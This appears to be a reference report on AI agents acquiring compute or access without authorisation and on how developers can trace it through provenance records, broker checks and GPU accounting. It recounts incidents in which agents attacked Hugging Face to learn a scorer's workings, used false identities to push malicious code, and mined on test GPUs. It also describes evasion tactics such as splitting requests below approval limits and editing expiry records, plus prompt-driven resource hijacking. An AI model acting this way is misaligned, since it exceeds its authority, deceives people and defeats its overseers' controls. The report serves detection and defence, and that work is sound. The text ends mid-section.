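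The agents obtained little of lasting use. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects.

AISI's authorisation is less clear than in the other cases. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people online. The actions went beyond what AISI intended, but a reviewer with only the written instructions would have found no rule against them. Because the grant was vague, the case is weaker evidence of disobedience than ROME's mining or the attack on Hugging Face.

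The first signal was again network traffic. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code proposal and ended all the runs within an hour. Over the following days, staff searched every run with automated tools and read transcripts. They found the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

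The 10 affected runs out of 122 don't establish a general rate of misconduct. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and used accounts and instructions it had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in other runs where one was available. AISI still can't tell when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, and it plans an independent review with METR.

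### Whether the agents wanted compute or access

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research organisation, finds "unauthorized resource acquisition" in both July incidents. IST distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if observed, from indications, which are documented evidence that those behaviours are occurring. Its framework grades risk from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of human control). An incident reaches Level 2 when it moves from a test environment into real systems and several indications point to the same indicator. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the July incidents at Level 2.

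IST also includes three incidents Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six runs, Claude models reached the production systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had believed the test environment had no internet access, and had told the models so. In one exercise, a model tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. It failed to get the money, but opened the account without paying. A software package it published then ran on fifteen real systems. This attempt to get money is closer to ordinary resource acquisition than anything in AISI's runs, but the model wanted the money for the exercise, not for compute.

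IST uses "resource" broadly. Its evidence in the Hugging Face case is that the agents had no legitimate basis for reaching the internet or the company's servers, which is a form of access that doesn't necessarily include using someone else's processors. METR examines why the agents attacked and concludes that they seemed mainly to want to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. This is compatible with IST's finding about what the agents took. IST itself attributes the incidents to a narrow focus on completing the task, not to any broader goal.

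OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* also describes the goal as stealing test solutions. METR's account of the motive has better support, because within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the answer that each task required. They believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for information about this check, which OpenAI was not using. None of these accounts includes a wish for more compute among the motives.

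OpenAI reports that the agents used the rented machine they took over at Modal to pass on requests, send results and run code inside Hugging Face's systems. The machine could run programs, so they had technically acquired compute, but its main attraction was that it had easier access to the internet than their sandboxes. Monitoring compute use at Modal might have shown only one customer's machine doing a little more work than usual.

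The incident did divert compute on a large scale. The agents ran on capacity that OpenAI had set aside for the test, and about 700 of them spent their running time attacking Hugging Face instead. By the definitions in this reference, this counts as unauthorised acquisition just as ROME's mining does, even though every agent was part of a run that OpenAI had approved. Outsiders can't calculate how much compute was diverted, because OpenAI withheld the agents' budgets to protect its intellectual property.

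The agents managed this running time as a shared resource. METR describes how the agent that started the main board handed its research to a newcomer with a much larger remaining budget. Others recruited agents for experiments that might ruin the recruits' own chances of passing, choosing ones with little budget left. In these examples, the agents shared out their existing budgets and did not try to enlarge them.

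OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board as their reasoning allowance increased. Task difficulty also had a strong effect. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A company that can't monitor every run closely could first monitor long runs on tasks that may be impossible.

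### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the agents obtained | What people had authorised | First signal | How investigators traced the cause | Was compute the aim? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, 2024 | At most, more running time | Experiments of limited length | Edits to the code | They read the edited code | Yes, to finish an assigned experiment | Whether the system treated the limit as a rule |
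| ROME | GPU time for mining, and an outside connection | Assigned tasks in a sandbox | Firewall alerts | They matched alert times to the agent's actions | Apparently, as a means of mining | The amount, the number of runs and the exact commands |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Access to servers, credentials and private data | A cybersecurity test without internet access | Staff observations in late May, then an alert on 27 June | They matched credentials across two companies, then messages to transcripts | No, on METR's account of the motive | Events outside the review period, and the reliability of AI-assisted analysis |
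| Anthropic's test runs, 2026 | Access to three organisations' systems | Exercises that Anthropic believed were offline | Anthropic's review of past runs | The same review | No, though one model sought money | How far the models believed the exercise was a simulation |
| AISI, July 2026 | Online accounts and false identities | A cybersecurity test with internet access | Unusual outgoing data | They searched and read transcripts | No, AISI attributes the actions to the assigned challenge | When the agents knew that their targets were real |

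Network security raised the alerts that started the investigations in the ROME and AISI cases, as well as OpenAI's alert of 27 June. None of the investigations began with an unexpected rise in GPU-hours. Compute records may still help with detection, because the recorded cases include only those that somebody caught and disclosed. An agent that starts an extra training job inside its developer's cluster may send nothing outside the cluster, in which case a firewall would not flag it.

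Recorded cases can give a misleading view of how agents divert compute, because some methods are easier to detect than others. Suppose agents divert compute 100 times, 50 times in ways that produce suspicious outside traffic and 50 times through extra internal jobs. If the company catches 80% of the first kind and 4% of the second, its records will contain 40 cases with outside traffic and two without. Anyone who studied only those records would conclude that diversion nearly always involves outside traffic, even though only half of the 100 cases did.

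The record is probably also biased towards cases with outside victims because these are more likely to be disclosed. Hugging Face had made the intrusion into its systems public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and AISI had to notify GitHub that AISI's agents had been active on the platform. When an agent uses only a few of its developer's spare GPUs, no other company needs a warning. The Alibaba-linked team published its account anyway, but other developers may have had similar cases and kept them private.

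Some evidence suggests that the public cases are a small part of the total. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents cheated, exceeded their authority or deceived the people in charge. That figure covers several kinds of misconduct, so it isn't a count of compute acquisitions.

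The available rates vary too much to serve as a base rate. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found one in 12. The difference may come more from the tests than from the models, since AISI gave every agent internet access and Anthropic had meant to block it. No rate is available for ROME. A developer could estimate a rate for its own agents by reviewing a random sample of ordinary runs, including those that raised no alarm.

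## Tracing compute requests made by agents inside a developer

AI developers now run so many authorized agents that a reviewer can't treat a compute request as suspicious just because an agent made it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest of six levels on a scale from Epoch AI, and means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic has not found the highest level, full autonomy, in any of the work it measured.

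OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, describes a similar change. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up a system, but researchers use coding agents throughout the day. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a human researcher worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's November update, whose main title is also *Research acceleration*, puts the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, about four times the mid-August figure. A Russian news report on the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than 10% were running at least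 16. People may not have started all of these agents themselves. OpenAI's September count of concurrent sessions included sub-agents, which other agents launch, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

Both companies measured their own work. Anthropic derived the 26% from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for measuring this and that AI systems may end up rating AI-generated work. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to employees'.

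Neither company says how many of its agents request compute. But launching training runs is common enough work for agents at OpenAI that the company measures how often they succeed without help, which was 35% of the time in the November update. A request from an agent is therefore routine, and by itself is almost no evidence that anything is wrong.

People can read only a small fraction of what agents do. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every agent action on Anthropic's platform before it runs. In August, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A separate monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week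 and that a person sees roughly one in every one to two million. The published figures don't show how many of the blocked or flagged cases involved compute. A reviewer who later tries to trace a particular acquisition will usually depend on records that the company's software collected automatically, before anyone had a reason to look at the request.

### What a provenance record should contain

A provenance record links a resource to the request, the identity and the human approval it came from. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to compare four ways of filtering training data. The agent decides to train four small models, each on eight GPUs for five hours, which would take 160 GPU-hours in total. A full record might look like this:

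| Field | What it should contain | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | An identifier for the agent, separate from the employee's account | Agent 4471 |
| Parent task | The assignment that the request serves | Task 208, comparing four data filters |
| Human approver | The person who granted the compute, and when | The engineer, Tuesday at 10:00 |
| Stated purpose | What the machines will do | Train four small test models |
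| Beneficiary | Who will use the results | The training-data team |
| Limit | The most that the agent may use | 200 GPU-hours, with at most 32 GPUs at once |
| Expiry | When the permission ends | Friday at 18:00 |
| Descendants | Every job, credential and agent that the request leads to | Four training jobs, and a sub-agent that charts the results |

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a system that controls acquisitions with most of the same fields. A grant specifies a task, permitted purposes and a period of validity. It can also cap the number of descendants and how many times one agent may pass its authority to another.

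Giving an agent its own identity separates its jobs from the engineer's in the log and lets the company cut off the agent without locking out the engineer. The identity should come from the system that issues credentials, not from the agent. Zhu and Wang do not accept as proof of who controls an agent any account names, email aliases or descriptions that the agent supplies.

Asking a person to approve every request would soon become impractical. By October, agents at OpenAI were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, according to the Russian report. If agents made one request per hour of work, each researcher would receive about 46 requests in an eight-hour day, or roughly one every ten minutes. A researcher approving requests at that rate would probably stop reading them. It is better for the record of each request to cite a limit the researcher granted in advance.

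The cluster measures how many GPUs a job used and for how long, so those fields are more reliable than the stated purpose, which the agent usually writes. A reviewer should compare the stated purpose with the code that ran. The record also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise the agent could change its own expiry date, much as The AI Scientist tried to extend its time limit.

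### Following one request from proposal to shutdown

The request for the four training jobs begins with the agent's proposal. If the record shows no parent task, the engineer may have asked for the comparison in conversation without opening a task, or the agent may have invented the work. The engineer's messages to the agent should show which happened, if the company kept them.

The engineer granted 200 GPU-hours and the jobs need 160, so the request needs no further approval, but a request for 400 would. If the engineer approved the extra compute after the jobs had started, the company ran them without permission for a while, though perhaps only because someone was in a hurry and fixed the paperwork later. If the approver is another agent, the reviewer has to trace the approvals back to a person with authority over the compute. If they don't lead to such a person, the acquisition is unauthorised.

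When the jobs start, the cluster's log should list them under Agent 4471. If it lists them under the engineer's login instead, the agent was most likely using the engineer's credentials. The reviewer can check by looking in the agent's transcript for a launch command at the time the jobs started. If there is one, the agent launched the jobs. If there isn't, and the engineer didn't launch them either, someone may have stolen the credentials.

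While the jobs run, the reviewer can compare what they do with the stated purpose. Suppose two of the 32 GPUs are training a model unrelated to data filters. If the engineer told the agent to add this model, the work is authorised and the record is just out of date. If the transcript shows that the agent chose the model on its own, the agent has diverted two GPUs. The instruction may also have come from someone else, for example in a document the agent read, so the reviewer needs to search the agent's inputs as well as its actions.

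All the jobs and the sub-agent should have stopped by Friday at 18:00. If one job is still running, the agent may have crashed before it could clean up. A changed expiry date is more informative, because the record should show which identity changed it. If it was the engineer's, a person probably extended the grant, but if it was the agent's, the agent extended its own permission. The reviewer should also look for descendants missing from the record, such as a scheduled script that restarts the jobs every night. Unless that script is linked to Task 208, next month's jobs would look like a new acquisition with no known origin.

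### Signals to watch

Few companies will investigate every request this closely, but automated checks can look for patterns across many records and flag the requests worth investigating.

| Signal | Ordinary explanation | What makes it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Requests beyond what the task needs | A margin for failed runs | The agent keeps the spare machines after the task succeeds |
| Repeated requests after a refusal | Software that retries automatically | The agent rewrites the justification or tries another approver, but the job stays the same |
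| Jobs that outlive their task | A crash, or forgotten cleanup | The job does new work, or restarts after people stop it |
| Many small requests under one parent task | An experiment with many settings | Most requests fall just below the size that needs approval |
| New credentials or agents created by a job | Division of work among sub-agents | They have wider permissions than the parent, or outlast it |
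| A justification that doesn't match the use | A change of plan | The agent gives the same justification again after the change |

To judge whether a request exceeds the task's need, a reviewer can compare it with the compute used for similar tasks. If earlier comparisons of data filters took between 100 and 250 GPU-hours, a request for 1,000 needs an explanation, whether a person or an agent makes it. The company-wide average is a poor baseline because legitimate use varies widely. At OpenAI, the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agent work a day in October, nearly ten times the median. A check that flagged everyone far above the median would mostly find the heaviest legitimate users.

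Repeated requests are easy to misread. Agents launch training runs successfully without help only 35% of the time, so many probably have to try again. If the log records only "request failed", a reviewer can't tell an agent that fixed a faulty setting from one that ignored a refusal. The company should therefore record the reason for each failure.

If a company requires approval only for requests above 50 GPU-hours, an agent could make 30 requests for 45 GPU-hours each and use 1,350 without approval. Stix and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a scheming system gradually gathers access and resources through its ordinary work on AI research. A reviewer can catch the 30 requests by adding up all requests that descend from the same parent task. But an agent might obtain a second grant and start a new count. Zhu and Wang address this by combining all grants from the same issuer to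 the same controlling party into one count, whatever name the agent uses.

Companies may also be losing an informal source of warnings. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI researchers now post less in an internal help channel, apparently because agents do much of the debugging, and that one team has closed its human-staffed support sessions. Colleagues who help with a failed job may notice that it is doing something odd. If an agent fixes the job instead, the company may have only its automated checks left.

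### Checking a resource before the agent can use it

A provenance record mostly helps after the event. Zhu and Wang want to stop an unapproved resource from becoming usable in the first place, and they argue that checking the purchase is not enough. Their system separates an acquisition into six events:

1. Propose: the agent asks for a resource, and the system decides whether to allow the attempt.
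2. Reserve: the system sets aside the money or quota.
3. Dispatch: the system sends the order to the provider.
4. Quarantine: the system receives the resource and keeps it where the agent can't use it.
5. Resolve: the system reads the provider's own records to find out what the resource can do.
6. Activate: the system makes a new decision about whether the agent may use the resource, given everything else that the agent already controls.

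In the paper's main example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The agent orders the machine, the price is within budget, the payment is valid and the provider confirms delivery. But the delivery includes an administrator's credential that works on outside networks. The purchase passes every check, even though the agent now has far more power than anyone meant to give it.

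A monitor needs to examine what the provider delivered, because payment records can't always distinguish a harmless order from a dangerous one. Two orders might produce identical payment records even though one returns a read-only machine and the other returns an administrator's credential. A monitor that sees only those records must treat both orders the same way, so it will either block the harmless one or allow the dangerous one.

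Spending limits also miss free resources. In another of the paper's examples, an agent uses four aliases to sign up for four free machines when its grant allows only one. An agent could also get a refund for a purchase but keep a credential that still works. Its budget would be restored, but it would still have the access it had bought.

After activation, the agent receives only a reference to the resource, and the system keeps the real credential. Each protected use goes through a broker, software between the agent and the provider that checks the permission again. Cloud companies already do part of this. Amazon Web Services, for example, separates permission to start a machine from permission to give that machine a particular set of access rights.

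Zhu and Wang tested the design on prepared sequences of events. The rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also tested the system while connected to Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolated containers. Both harmless requests succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorised container. These results suggest that the software follows its own rules, but they are little evidence of how it would cope with a capable agent looking for a gap. Even if the 16 unsafe requests had been a random sample of real attempts, a system that let through 17% of such attempts would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 16.

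The paper also proves several safety properties, assuming that every acquisition and every protected use passes through the broker. This assumption matters because agents can use compute without ordering it. In the recorded cases, ROME mined on GPUs it already had, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into other machines. A developer would therefore need to block other routes to compute, for instance by restricting network access, and limit what agents can run on the machines they already have.

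The system also won't activate a resource unless it can establish what the resource can do, or at least set a safe upper bound on it. This is sensible for security, but it could make unfamiliar providers hard to use and tempt busy engineers to bypass the broker.

### Agents outside the company's records

An engineer can also install an agent on a work computer without telling the company. The agent acts with the engineer's privileges, which may include access to the cluster. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies whether a company can find such agents on Windows computers.

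An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so do programs that install software packages and administrators' automation scripts. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. A detector that uses only the pattern of programs and connections can't distinguish an agent from its twin.

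The researchers tested this argument on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 benign workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every benign twin as an agent. The researchers' own tool, Agent Detector, flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most of the runs. It did better because it also identifies the service at the other end of the connection, using a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services, and combines this with evidence from configuration files and installed software. The test was too small to establish error rates for a whole company, but it shows why behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish agents from their benign twins.

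Agent Detector can miss agents depending on when it scans. For some AI services, it can identify a connection only during the one to five minutes that the computer stores the service's name. An agent that worked on and off appeared in only about one scan in three. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of finding such an agent, eight hourly scans would find it at least once about 96% of the time. An agent that did all its work within an hour might be scanned only once. The tool can also miss agents that connect through a relay with an unfamiliar address.

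This method would be less useful inside an AI developer, where many approved programs contact a language model all day. The company would still have to compare the agents it detects with its register of issued identities, then ask the owner of the computer running each unmatched agent about it.

Most unregistered agents probably exist because an employee wanted a convenient tool. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules. An unregistered agent is therefore weak evidence that an AI system acted on its own, but some compute requests under the employee's name may have come from the agent.

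Agents also leave behind scripts and automations, some of which can create more. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show that their number grows exponentially if they create new ones faster than the organisation removes them. They present this as an argument about what matters, not as a measurement. Such a script could explain why a job starts under an engineer's account months after the engineer and the agent have finished the work.

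### Agents that serve an outsider

A registered agent with valid credentials may still be using compute for someone outside the company. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this resource hijacking. The attacker persuades an agent to use a GPU on the attacker's behalf, without stealing the GPU or the credential that controls it. An agent may refuse to give a stranger access to its company's GPUs but still agree to train the stranger's model on them.

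The researchers built ResourceHijackBench, a set of 900 attack prompts based on 300 scenarios, to measure how often this works. The scenarios cover computing hardware, credentials, budgets and other resources that agents can use. Each one runs in a simulated environment that records what the agent does, because an agent may claim to have taken an action when it hasn't. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 70.0% to 89.6% across four language models. In a paired comparison, their success rate was 62 to 84 percentage points higher than that of attempts to obtain the resource itself.

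These rates come from prompts that the researchers designed as attacks, so they don't show how often outsiders hijack agents in practice. But given the gap between the two kinds of attack, an agent's refusal to hand over a credential is weak evidence that it won't use that credential for the wrong person. Monitoring individual operations may not catch this misuse either, because running a training job on a GPU is part of the agent's normal work.

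Zeng and colleagues compare where the task came from, who owns the resource, what the owner allows and who benefits. Their defence, ResGate, makes part of this comparison before the agent starts work. A small language model identifies which resource a request would use and how. Ordinary code then checks whether the person making the request has permission, using their authenticated identity rather than anything written in the request. With one of the agent programs they tested, ResGate cut the average success rate of attacks from 84.1% to 23.6%. For hardware such as GPUs and servers, the rate fell from 76.9% to 12.7%. The agent completed 89.3% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 90.4% without the defence.

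ResGate checks only the user's initial request, so it could miss an instruction that the agent reads later in a web page or document. It also can't help much if the person making the request has permission to use the GPUs but wants them for an outsider.

A hijacked acquisition falls outside the four classes for the same reason as an employee's secret project, because a person without the authority to grant the compute started it. The provenance record may still show the correct agent identity, credential and parent task, so the reviewer has to find the instruction that led to the job and check where the results went. Alibaba's team did part of this check with ROME when it established that none of the prompts included a request for mining. If a prompt or a document had included one, the same GPU use and firewall alerts would have pointed to an outsider using the agent.

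## Balancing the compute accounts

An agent can use compute without requesting it, so tracing requests isn't enough. A developer can also balance its compute accounts, starting with all the GPU-hours it had in a period and subtracting every use it can explain:

unexplained remainder = available GPU-hours − approved jobs − idle time − maintenance and failures

A large remainder can mean that a program used the machines without leaving a job record, or that the company measured one of the terms badly. A reviewer therefore needs to know how large the measurement errors usually are.

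### How to measure each term

| Term | Where the company finds it | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Available GPU-hours | Hardware inventory and rental contracts | The inventory counts a GPU from its delivery date, although it started work days later |
| Approved jobs | The cluster's job log, matched with approvals | The log rounds start and end times, or counts a shared GPU twice |
| Idle time | Activity counters or power readings for each GPU | The counters sample too rarely, or the company counts every unassigned GPU as idle |
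| Maintenance and failures | Repair tickets and automatic health checks | Technicians close tickets late |

The equation subtracts only approved jobs, so jobs that were logged but not approved stay in the remainder. A reviewer should list these first, because the log already identifies them. The balance is most useful for the rest of the remainder.

Idle time is the easiest term to get wrong. A scheduler lists a GPU as free when no job holds it, but a program that bypasses the scheduler may be running there. If the company counts every free GPU as idle, it will subtract that program's hours as idle time and miss them. It should therefore measure activity on the GPU itself. It also shouldn't calculate idle time by subtracting the other terms from the total, because the remainder would then always be zero.

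Some errors don't affect the remainder, such as recording an hour of an approved job as idle time. Counting the same hour twice makes the remainder too small, which could hide real use. For example, when a GPU fails during a job, the job log may count the rest of the reservation as job time while a repair ticket counts the same hours as maintenance. A remainder far below zero is a clear sign of double counting, since a cluster can't supply more hours than it has.

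### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance to check whether anyone has diverted uranium or plutonium. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock that the plant measures at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, its books show 520 kg. If it then measures 519 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for.

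The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) interprets this number differently for different plants. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) says the result should be zero in a plant that handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and anything else indicates a problem to investigate. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, some difference is normal because every measurement has an error. The expected errors listed in the glossary include 0.2% of the material for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for uranium fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste storage.

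A compute account includes both items that can be counted and quantities that have to be measured. GPUs have serial numbers, so a count of the chips should match the inventory exactly. The company has to measure GPU-hours, so that part of the account will rarely balance perfectly.

The comparison fails because compute is harder to audit than uranium. An inspector who doubts the books can weigh the uranium again, but a GPU-hour is gone once it has passed, so a reviewer can only consult records that the company made at the time. Diverted uranium also leaves its container, whereas a GPU stays in its rack while it does unapproved work, so counting the chips would never reveal a case like ROME's. Finally, an agent may have access to the logs on which the balance depends and be able to edit them.

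Some of the IAEA's other practices would still work for compute. The agency distinguishes an adjustment, which records an unexplained difference, from a correction, which fixes a known mistake and must identify the entry it changes. A company that followed this rule could not make a remainder disappear by relabelling it as maintenance. The IAEA also supplements its accounts with seals and cameras. When these show an anomaly, it checks the material itself before concluding that any is missing. A firewall alert can likewise prompt investigators to check how the compute was used.

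### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 GPUs and balances its account for a 30-day month.

| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 GPUs × 30 days × 24 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Approved jobs | 6,480,000 |
| Idle time | 500,000 |
| Maintenance and failures | 180,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 40,000 |

The remainder is 0.56% of the total, equivalent to about 56 GPUs running all month. To judge whether this is unusual, the reviewer compares it with the standard error, the typical size of the measurement error in the balance. If the standard error is 0.3% of available hours, or 21,600 GPU-hours, the remainder is 1.9 standard errors. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a remainder at least this large would appear by chance in about one month in 31. This is weak evidence of anything unusual, especially for a company that does the calculation every month.

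The 0.3% is an assumption, and a real company would need to estimate its own. If the errors in the four terms are independent, the reviewer can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, errors of 10,000 GPU-hours in available time, 18,000 in approved jobs, 5,000 in idle time and 4,000 in maintenance combine to about 21,600. Halving the error in approved jobs would cut the combined error to about 14,900, and the same remainder would be 2.7 standard errors. Halving the error in idle time would make almost no difference. The company could also test its estimate by running a job of known size without recording it and checking whether the remainder grows by that amount.

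The reviewer should look for ordinary explanations before suspecting diversion. If 500 of the GPUs started running three days later than the inventory shows, that delay accounts for 36,000 of the missing 40,000 GPU-hours.

A small percentage can be a lot of compute. The same share of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would be about $50 million. Such a loss wouldn't show up in spending figures, because they don't separate idle hours from hours in use.

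### Smaller pools and shorter periods

The same 40,000 GPU-hours would be much stronger evidence in a smaller account. Suppose they all went missing from a pool of 1,000 GPUs, or 720,000 GPU-hours a month, that the company balances separately. With the same relative error of 0.3%, the pool's standard error is 2,160 GPU-hours, so the remainder is 18.5 standard errors. Ordinary measurement error could not plausibly explain this, though a gross mistake such as a wrong inventory still could.

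If the company investigates only remainders above three standard errors, it could miss about 90 GPUs running all month in the account for the whole cluster, but only about nine in the account for the pool.

This gain depends on the loss being concentrated in one pool. If the 40,000 GPU-hours came equally from ten such pools, each would be missing 4,000, which is again only 1.9 standard errors. If the pools' errors are independent, they partly cancel when the reviewer adds the pools together. The combined standard error is then about 6,800 GPU-hours, and the total loss is 5.9 standard errors. If all the pools share the same fault, such as a rounding rule in the job log, nothing cancels and the total loss is still only 1.9 standard errors. A company with shared errors would gain more from fixing that fault than from dividing the cluster further.

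Shorter accounting periods help in the same way when an agent uses a lot of compute in a short burst. An unrecorded job of 2,000 GPU-hours would be less than a tenth of a standard error in the monthly account for the whole cluster, which is too small to detect. In a daily account with the same relative error, it would be 2.8 standard errors.

But the relative error may not stay the same. Logging 12 hours of a 100-GPU job on the wrong day moves 1,200 GPU-hours, which is nearly 17 standard errors in the daily account of a 1,000-GPU pool. A surplus on one day and an equal shortfall on the next usually indicate this kind of timing mistake.

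More accounts also produce more false alarms. Ten pools with daily balances would give the company 300 results a month, and about seven of these would exceed an alarm threshold of two standard errors by chance. A threshold of three standard errors would reduce that to about one every two and a half months, but would let larger diversions go undetected.

A slow, steady diversion is easier to detect over a longer period. The IAEA adds up the material unaccounted for over several periods, and a developer could do the same with its remainders. If 40,000 GPU-hours disappeared every month for a year, the total would be 480,000, or 6.4 standard errors if the monthly errors were independent. But a constant measurement bias would also add up month after month, so a year of data wouldn't help to distinguish it from a diversion.

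Separate accounts also create more bookkeeping when one team lends GPUs to another. The IAEA compares the amount of nuclear material the shipping site reported with the amount the receiving site measured, and records the difference. Lending and borrowing teams would both need to record each GPU loan so that their entries could be compared in the same way, and a company that rents machines could compare its own log with the provider's invoice. A company that shares its compute across all workloads, as Anthropic does, could still keep a separate account for each data centre or group of racks.

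### What a balanced account misses

The remainder can be zero even if some compute went to uses people didn't intend. If an agent diverts GPUs inside an approved job, as ROME did, the log records every hour as approved.

A company can estimate how much energy each program on a machine uses. *Learning Process Energy Profiles from Node-Level Power Data* (2025) describes a model that does this by combining resource monitoring with energy readings for the whole machine. Its prediction error was about 3.5% of the average energy in each measurement interval. If the method worked as well on a GPU server, it should detect a program that used a quarter of the machine's energy, but not one that used 1%.

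Balancing the accounts also doesn't reveal approved jobs that nobody needed. If a busy manager approves every experiment an agent proposes, the company's compute use may grow well beyond what people wanted.

To find such jobs, a reviewer could randomly sample approved jobs and ask the people named as beneficiaries what they did with the results. Unused results are only weak evidence of a problem, because many legitimate experiments fail or answer a question that no longer matters. A large difference in use would be more informative, such as people using the results of 60% of the jobs that engineers propose but only 10% of those that agents propose. The reviewer would have to compare similar kinds of work, since engineers may give agents the more speculative experiments.

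### Comparing compute with results

Another way to check approved jobs is to compare the compute they used with what they produced. For a training run, a reviewer can estimate the GPU-hours it should have needed:

expected GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) estimates the number of operations using a common rule for language models, six operations per model parameter for each token of training data. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²² operations. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 312 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation, the run should need about 93,500 GPU-hours.

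If the log shows 110,000 GPU-hours, the run used 18% more than expected. An agent may have diverted the difference, but utilisation of 34% would explain it equally well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given job and cluster as an open technical problem. A developer can draw on records from its own earlier runs, but this check will still usually be much less precise than the balance. Its main value is that it covers hours already counted as approved in the balance.

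Operation counts can also be misleading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may execute 1.5 × 10²⁵. A reviewer who ignored this could mistake a normal engineering choice for a large diversion of compute.

One measure of utilisation counts only the operations the model needs for the tokens it processed, while another counts everything the chip executed. A gap between them means the chip did work that the first measure doesn't include, such as repeated calculations or another program. To tell which, the reviewer can rerun a short part of the training from a saved copy of the model on a clean machine. If the gap remains, the training code is causing it. If it disappears, something else was probably running on the original machine.

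Re-running part of the job also tests whether the recorded training took place, because the result should match the next saved copy of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this method needs one to five more years of development before countries could use it to check each other. Much of the difficulty comes from protecting secret code and models from the inspectors, which would be less of a problem for a company checking its own runs.

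The reviewer can also compare training progress with that of earlier runs. Suppose the log records 1 trillion training tokens, but the model performs like similar models trained on 800 billion. The job may have processed fewer tokens than it recorded and used the remaining time for something else. Poor data or a badly chosen setting could also cause the weaker performance.

The expected GPU-hours for a training run also help interpret the remainder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data-centre operator could show that it has too little unverified compute left for a violation. In the worked example, the remainder plus two standard errors is 83,200 GPU-hours. That is less than the 93,500 needed for the 7-billion-parameter model, so an agent probably couldn't have completed that run in the unexplained hours alone. It could still have trained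 a smaller model, or used hours that the company recorded as idle or approved.

### Checking with a power meter

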